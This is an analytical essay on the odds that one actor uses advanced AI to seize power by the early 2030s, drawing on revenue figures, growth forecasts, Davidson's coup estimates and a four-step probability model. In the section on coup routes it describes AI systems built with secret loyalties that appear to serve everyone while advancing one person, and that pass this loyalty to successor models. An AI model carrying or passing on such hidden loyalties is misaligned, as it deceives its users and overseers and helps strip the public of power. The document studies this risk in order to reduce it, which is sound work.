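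World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company's revenue of $70 billion is equivalent to about 0.06% of it. That revenue would have to grow about 860-fold to equal half of world output. If world output stayed the same, this would take about six years, until near the end of 2032, with revenue tripling every year, or nearly ten years with revenue doubling.

Tripling would be slow by Anthropic's standards. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). But quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by more than 30 and the second by less than five. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its growth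 could decline. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in October and November.

Revenue also overstates a company's contribution to output, which is what the company sells minus what it buys from other companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so its contribution was less than half of its revenue. If revenue triples every year, this correction delays the date by only about nine months, so the extrapolation has to fail for other reasons.

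The size of the market for knowledge work limits the share of world output that an AI company could earn from it. Anthropic's prospectus values the world's knowledge work in 2025 at $40 trillion. A company paid full price for all of it would earn a third of world output. But competition would probably push the price of AI work well below human wages, and at a tenth of that price the company would earn about 3%.

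Falling prices limit AI's share of world output even if people use it much more. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which different tasks depend on one another, as a building needs both an architect and a bricklayer. Under its assumptions, if the cost of one task falls to a quarter of what it was, spending on that task falls by half relative to spending on other tasks. As AI got cheaper, a growing share of spending would therefore go to tasks it could not yet do.

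Computing power is another limit. Dylan Patel has said that Anthropic earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt of data-centre capacity. At that rate, $60 trillion of revenue would take 1,200 GW, more than three times the world total that *Europe 2031* forecasts for 2031. A company could not pass half of world output by selling access to AI at anything like today's prices. It would have to own much of the rest of the economy, as in Davidson's appendix.

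### Economists' growth forecasts

Most economists expect far less growth than Davidson's argument requires. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) give the full results in a working paper of the same name.

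The survey offered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average, and the forecasters with strong records gave it 12.6%. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030, and by only 3.3% in the rapid scenario.

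The reasons economists gave were that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably, that the population is ageing, and that power plants and data centres are slow to build. Their disagreement with Davidson is therefore mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and faster progress in AI would not by itself settle it. Karger and colleagues also found that forecasts within their survey differed more over the economic effects of AI than over how fast it would improve.

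Other researchers' forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collects estimates that range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to growth of 30% a year by 2035, in a model from Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, says he does not expect such growth in the United States within ten years. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade.

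A paper by Korinek and colleagues, published by Anthropic's institute, describes three scenarios in which US economic growth in 2030 is 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4%. It doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The table shows how long the United States would take to go from a quarter to half of world output at several of these rates. It assumes that the rest of the world keeps growing at about 3% a year and gains nothing from AI, which favours the United States.

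| Annual US growth | Where the rate comes from | Time to reach half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median economist, all scenarios together | Never, since the US share falls |
| 3.3% | Median economist, rapid AI progress, to 2030 | Centuries |
| 5.3% | Median AI expert, rapid AI progress, late 2040s | About 50 years |
| 15.4% | Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, 2030 | About 9 years |
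| 30% | Aschenbrenner's suggestion | About 5 years |

In the extreme scenario, AI makes the American economy 32% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. If no other country benefited, the US share of world output would rise from 25% to about 31%, and at 15.4% annual growth it would pass half around 2036. For the United States to reach half by the early 2030s, growth of 30% or more would have to begin almost immediately and stay within its borders, but technology that produced such growth would be very hard to keep in one country.

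The economists may be too cautious. Their survey closed months before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and the model used by Korinek and colleagues leaves out robotics and some ways AI could speed up its own development. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that there are about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. That is a serious possibility, but most of the period covered by the estimate comes after the early 2030s.

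### What an actor would still need people for

An actor that controlled the best AI would still depend on people in at least five areas.

| Need | Who could refuse to help | What the actor would need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Engineers and technicians at companies in several countries | A complete chip industry of its own |
| Electricity | Construction crews, plant operators and fuel suppliers | Automated power stations, grids and fuel supply |
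| Physical work | Builders, electricians, drivers and miners | Capable robots, and factories to make and repair them |
| Armed force | Soldiers, police, mechanics and commanders | Autonomous weapons that it can supply and maintain |
| Administration | Officials, judges, tax collectors and managers | AI that can run offices and that others obey |

A refusal to cooperate would take effect much faster in some areas than in others. Chips already in a data centre keep working for years, so a boycott by chipmakers would weaken the actor slowly. If the people who run the power station walked out, the data centre could lose power within hours.

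Office work is the most likely to be automated first, but forecasts still show many people employed in it. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs is only 21.5% lower in 2030 than in mid-2026. A government that prioritized automation could automate its work faster than the average employer, but it would still need people to accept its decisions.

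Automating offices could also make an actor more dependent on manual workers. In the same scenario, wages in jobs that AI does not directly affect, such as construction and electrical work, are 34% higher than they would have been without AI, because those workers become relatively scarce. An electrician's refusal to work would then harm the actor more than it would today.

Few forecasts cover the complete end of human work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the estimated date for full automation of labour in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2164 to 2116 in a single update. A 48-year shift makes the estimate weak evidence for any particular date, but it does show that most researchers are far from expecting AI to be fully independent of human cooperation in the early 2030s. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's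 survey expected 55% of American adults still to be working or looking for work in 2050, even after rapid AI progress.

### Forecasts for robots and armies

The same survey contains one of the few dated forecasts for robots. In its moderate scenario for 2030, to which economists gave 47%, robots can navigate homes and do basic chores. In the rapid scenario, to which they gave 14%, robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Respondents chose the scenario that best matched AI as a whole, so the 14% is not exactly a probability for the robots, because a world with excellent software but clumsy robots might still count as rapid progress.

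The scenarios also describe which tasks robots could do as cheaply and reliably as people, but they don't include the number of robots. An actor would need millions of them, along with mines, factories and repair shops that ran without human staff. If physical capital doubled once a year, as Davidson first estimated, an actor that began with 1% of what it needed would take almost seven years to build the rest.

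Dated forecasts of military automation are even rarer. The survey covers research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics, but not warfare. A robot that could work in any factory could presumably load lorries and repair vehicles for an army. Fighting is harder to automate because an enemy will jam signals, set traps and look for flaws in the software.

### Partial independence within one state's security forces

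A ruler could become dangerous long before AI replaced a whole army. Most seizures of power depend on fairly few people who guard buildings, run communications, make arrests and decide whether to shoot. If AI did enough of this work, the ruler would need the loyalty of far fewer people and could choose them more carefully.

Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if everyone involved obeys, and each person independently has a 95% chance of obeying. With 100 people, the order has less than a 1% chance of success. With ten, it has about a 60% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real soldiers watch one another, so obedience and mutiny both spread. But cutting the number of people who must obey can remove most of the protection that refusal provides, even if the army still depends on its soldiers.

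This kind of independence would not require a lead over other countries or much of the world's compute. Surveillance, planning and drone control do not all require the best model, so an open-weight model might be enough. This independence could therefore arrive before the dates in any of the economic forecasts, and in a country with no leading AI company.

A government that used a company's closed model in place of soldiers would depend on the developer instead, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. The soldiers' power to refuse would pass partly to the developer. It would disappear only if the government controlled the model itself or the developer was willing to help.

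Human mechanics, suppliers and officials could still stop a partly automated force, but more slowly than soldiers who refuse to fire. A ruler who needed the force for only a few days might not have to replace its human support staff.

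## Published odds of a seizure of power, and what would change them

Tom Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% over 30 years. The few other published figures concern different events, such as the end of American democracy from any cause. None of these figures is the probability that one actor will cross a stated threshold of control over AI by a stated year, so a forecaster would have to build that number from smaller estimates.

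### Three routes to a coup

A coup normally needs some active supporters and many more people who don't resist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways to stage a coup without this cooperation, using AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and cyberattacks.

- **AI loyal to leaders.** A head of state or commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person instead of the law. This could happen openly, if the leader argues that military machines should simply follow the chain of command.
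- **Secret loyalties.** Someone who builds AI systems makes them appear to serve everyone while they advance one person's interests. If those systems then build their successors, they can pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Company leaders have such access whenever they withhold a model, but government officials would have to intervene to get it.

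These routes have different requirements. Exclusive access requires a lead over rivals, and Davidson thinks secret loyalties would more or less require AI to do most AI research. A ruler with an obedient automated army doesn't need a lead over rivals or AI that does most AI research.

### Davidson's 10%

Davidson gave his estimate in a July 2025 podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he put the risk from existing political trends alone, without AI, at around 2%. AI therefore accounts for about four fifths of the risk he sees.

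When asked about the next five years, Davidson called the question tough and gave no number. He saw a risk that soon only because AI might automate its own research. He couldn't rule out that this would happen within three years of the interview, that a few people would control superintelligent AI a year later, and that they would take power a year after that, in 2030.

If the 10% were spread evenly over 30 years, the risk would be about 0.35% a year, or 1.7% over five years. But Davidson thinks the risk will rise as governments and armies adopt advanced AI, then fall if those systems refuse to help anyone seize power. The five-year risk could therefore be well below 1.7% if automation comes late, or a large part of the 10% if it comes soon.

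In another interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson called the 10% "very made up" and explained his reasoning. He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would build superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some influence. He was more doubtful that an executive would go as far as building a secret loyalty into the AI, and that the plan would work. He suggested 40% for each of these two steps, which multiply to 16%, and called the result roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a head of state could seize power by a separate route. If each route had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be close to 20%.

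In April 2025 he had declined to give 80,000 Hours a percentage, saying only that he couldn't confidently put the risk below 1%. His reasoning would therefore fit almost any figure from 1% to 20%.

Davidson also discussed which types of coup are most likely, but gave no numbers. He sees a very large risk in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their rulers start with so much power. In the United States, he thinks a company would have the advantage of controlling its own AI from the start, but it would have to hide its AI's secret loyalty from employees, customers and auditors, perhaps for years. A president would have the advantage of being able to act in public and claim to be following the law.

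AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that companies face another obstacle, because an executive who had trained AI to deceive everyone else would have reason to fear that it was deceiving him too. Davidson replied that the company might trust its own tests, which could be better than anything outsiders had. But he agreed that a company worried about this would hesitate to spread its AI through the armed forces.

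Some kinds of seizure could come sooner than others. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a group with superhuman AI could conceivably build its own armed force within a few years. Automating a national army would probably take longer, and people would see it coming. An elected leader might need ten years to remove every check on his power, but after four, opponents could have no realistic chance of stopping him.

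Davidson based his 10% estimate partly on conditions in mid-2025, when the US government showed no interest in regulating AI companies and the country was constraining its president poorly. The government has since blocked or delayed several models. This restrains the companies but gives more power to the executive branch, the other actor Davidson worried about. Some of the risk has probably shifted from companies to the presidency, and the total may not have fallen.

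### Forecasts of related events

The AI 2027 team has also guessed how likely a chief executive is to become a dictator by using AI. Their answers in 2025 ranged from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not take over themselves. They thought the probability would be higher if it also covered a small group seizing power together. The estimates have no end date, so they can't be converted into a forecast for the early 2030s.

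Questions on forecasting platforms cover democracy and coups more generally. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, according to *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025). This is far above Davidson's 2% for a coup without AI, even though it covers a much shorter period. The gap can be this large because a country can stop counting as a democracy without a coup. Metaculus users gave only a 3% chance that Donald Trump would be in power beyond 2028, so the possibility that he refuses to leave can't account for most of the 25%.

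Metaculus' *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* gives a 69% chance for Haiti and 25% for Russia, again from any cause. A coup in Russia would normally remove the ruler, whereas Davidson fears that a ruler with loyal AI could become impossible to remove.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts saw a 5% chance that five or more of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. This outcome would not necessarily put a single actor in control, because the authoritarian governments could be competing with one another.

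Estimates of the chance of a coup also leave out slower ways of gaining power. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the coup paper with Davidson and Finnveden, emphasised gradual concentration of power in an interview with Qureshi in December 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that experts disagree about whether deliberate seizures, extreme wealth or control over information would matter most. The chance that one actor gains dangerous control by any path is at least as high as the chance of doing so through a coup, and could be much higher.

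### Building a probability from steps

Consider the route in which one actor automates AI research, has it alone for a while and uses it to take control. Its probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C),

where the letters stand for the four steps in the table. The cautious and alarmed inputs are illustrations, not estimates. The last column shows the result when only that step changes from its cautious to its alarmed value.

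| Step | Cautious | Alarmed | Cautious result with this step alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2031 | 20% | 80% | 0.16% |
| B: one actor has it alone for long enough to matter | 10% | 50% | 0.20% |
| C: rivals and institutions fail to respond in time | 20% | 60% | 0.12% |
| D: the actor uses its advantage to seize control | 10% | 40% | 0.16% |
| All four steps | 0.04% | 9.6% | |

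The cautious inputs give a probability of 0.04%, and the alarmed ones give 9.6%. B makes the largest difference because its alarmed value is five times its cautious one. A's two values are further apart in percentage points, but they differ only by a factor of four, and the ratio is what matters when inputs are multiplied. Replacing B alone with its cautious value would cut the alarmed result to 1.9%.

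Forecasters have some evidence for A and B. The cautious value for A is slightly above the 14% chance that economists gave to very rapid AI progress by 2030. The alarmed value covers three more years than Jack Clark's 60% forecast. The AI Futures Project's revisions show that new evidence can change such inputs quickly. The cautious value for B reflects how close the leading developers are to one another, while the alarmed value allows for the possibility that one of them has a hidden lead.

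The estimates for C and D are based on much less evidence. A cautious forecaster could reasonably give D 2% instead of 10%, since no executive of a frontier developer has tried to overthrow a government. D would then have a twentyfold range and would matter more than any other step.

The year 2031 also applies only to A, and a seizure of power might come years after automation. A forecaster estimating the odds of a seizure by 2031 would have to consider whether automation will arrive early enough for the other steps to follow by then, which would lower the odds.

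### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the right overall probability only if the forecaster estimates each one assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating each step separately can make the result badly wrong.

Suppose a fast future and a slow future are equally likely. Each of the four steps has an 80% chance in the fast future and a 20% chance in the slow one. All four steps then happen in 41% of fast futures and 0.16% of slow ones, so the overall chance of all four is about 21%. Multiplying the four steps' average chances, which are 50% each, gives about 6%, which is too low.

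Very fast AI progress could similarly bring automated research sooner, make a lead of a few months more valuable, and leave courts and legislatures less time to act. Treating these developments as independent makes the calculated risk too low.

The opposite error is also possible, because a company that visibly pulled ahead would alarm its competitors and its government, so its long lead might make institutions more likely to respond. A secret lead would provoke no such response, so C depends on how B comes about.

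The number of steps can also bias the answer. If a forecaster splits C into the failure of the courts, Congress, the army, the press and rival companies, and gives each a 60% chance of failing, multiplying those chances gives less than 8%. But a single cause, such as a convincing threat from China, could make several of them fail together.

Finally, the calculation covers only one route. A president with a loyal automated army could skip B, and perhaps A as well. The total risk is the sum of the risks from every route, minus any overlap.

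### Agreements to slow research

An agreement to slow frontier research would reduce the odds if every developer near the frontier kept to it, because automated research would arrive later and institutions would have more time to respond. Davidson expects the risk of an AI-enabled coup to emerge and be resolved within about four years, without an election in between. Extending that period to eight years would give voters at least one chance to react.

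Dario Amodei's proposal of September 2026 would have mixed effects on the odds. Slower research would lower them. But if democracies kept the largest possible lead, as he wants, one country, though not one company, would be more likely to hold the most capable AI. Giving the government power to block training, as he suggested, would strengthen the executive unless courts or Congress shared control of that power. The shared limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed would reduce the odds more clearly if they applied equally to every developer.

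The US–China dialogue could change the odds because a common argument against slowing AI development is that the US would fall behind China. Davidson and colleagues warn that competition could push armies to adopt autonomous systems without adequate safeguards. A limit that each country could verify would reduce that pressure, but talks that produce no limits would change the odds very little.

Evaluators working inside the companies could make it harder to hide a lead or a secret loyalty. METR, working at Anthropic, found an acceleration that was not visible in the company's public models. How much evaluators reduce the risk depends on who sees their findings. If they report only to the president's officials, they may help the executive branch more than they restrain it. Davidson suggests watching whether Congress, the courts and the public can see how companies and the executive branch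 use dangerous capabilities.

### The training pauses of 2026

A pause in training affects the odds mainly by changing how far ahead the leading developer is. OpenAI stopped training models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. If a developer with a two-month lead stops for two weeks while its rivals continue at their usual speed, it loses about a quarter of that lead. If only the second-placed developer stops, the lead grows by two weeks. If everyone stops together, the lead stays the same but institutions gain two weeks.

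Such short pauses barely delay automated research. They matter more as evidence that a leading developer will give up some of its lead over a safety concern. That evidence should slightly lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that developers will race ahead whatever the danger. However, a company may be less willing to stop when it believes it is weeks from automating its research.

A pause in public releases could raise the odds of a seizure of power if the developer keeps training models, because only its own staff would have access to the best AI. Forecasters should therefore check whether a pause covers internal research as well as sales.

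### A collapse in AI investment

A collapse in investment would delay automated research but might concentrate it among fewer developers. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the economics of AI favour a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve most cheaply. Developing a frontier model costs a great deal, serving another customer costs little, and competing models are similar. A crash would push the industry towards monopoly by eliminating companies that depend on new investment.

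A sudden loss of funding could force OpenAI or Anthropic to merge or sell because they have long-term computing bills. Google could rely on income from its other businesses and take back chips it now rents out. If the loss of funding also ruined the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, a leader's capabilities would take longer to reach everyone else.

The delay caused by a crash would probably matter more than the loss of rivals. Suppose that, in the alarmed calculation, a crash cut the chance of automated research by 2031 from 80% to 40% and raised the chance of one actor having it alone from 50% to 70%. The result would fall from 9.6% to 6.7%. The chance of one actor having it alone would have to double to cancel out the delay. But the crash might only postpone the risk, since investment could recover after 2031 in an industry with fewer competitors.

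### Wider sharing of frontier models

Wider access to advanced AI reduces the chance that one group can use it against people who have nothing comparable. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent groups. If a model is too dangerous for the public, Davidson would at least give political parties and different parts of government access to its strategic abilities.

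Adding a second frontier developer may lower the odds of a seizure of power far more than adding a sixth. Davidson argues that two companies with separately trained models could check each other's systems for secret loyalties. An army could also buy AI from both and let one company's AI shut down machines run by the other's. 80,000 Hours suggests that the number of frontier developers could grow if progress depended less on expensive training and more on the computing power a model uses while it runs.

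Publishing the best models would make it less likely that one actor dominates the world, but could make it easier for rulers to entrench themselves in individual countries, even those with no AI industry. Restrictions like those on Anthropic's Mythos have the opposite effects.

Export controls, a conflict over Taiwan and the theft of model weights would also change who has access to advanced AI.

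### Whether slowing or centralising would itself concentrate power

Critics of a slowdown can point out that someone has to enforce it. An authority able to inspect every large data centre and stop any training run would have more control over AI than any government has now. Limits could also protect the leading companies, because newcomers would struggle to meet the same rules.

Slowing military automation alone could also be dangerous. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, argued that the United States should automate its military only as much as it must to keep up with China. Davidson replied that if the military held back while companies built large numbers of robots, a privately controlled force might be able to overpower it.

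On enforcement, Davidson distinguishes setting limits on AI from giving it orders. A rule that forbids AI systems to help with a coup does not make them loyal to the government that wrote it. Officials who tried to use such rules for their own gain would need many colleagues to cooperate, and the companies would notice and could tell the public. This argument is much stronger for published rules than for secret ones, such as those the US government applied to the newest models in 2026.

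Davidson largely agrees with the critics about merging developers. He would prefer several competing projects under strong regulation, though he thinks a carefully designed national project could be safer than the present situation, in which little constrains either companies or the executive. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

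The four-step calculation gives a sense of how good a single project's safeguards would have to be. Merging a country's developers would make sole possession (B) much more likely, especially if foreign rivals were far behind. If B rose from 50% to 100% in the alarmed case, the combined chance of C and D would have to fall from 24% to 12% just to keep the overall risk unchanged. The safeguards would have to halve the chance of a successful seizure, and they would have to hold against the people in charge of the project.
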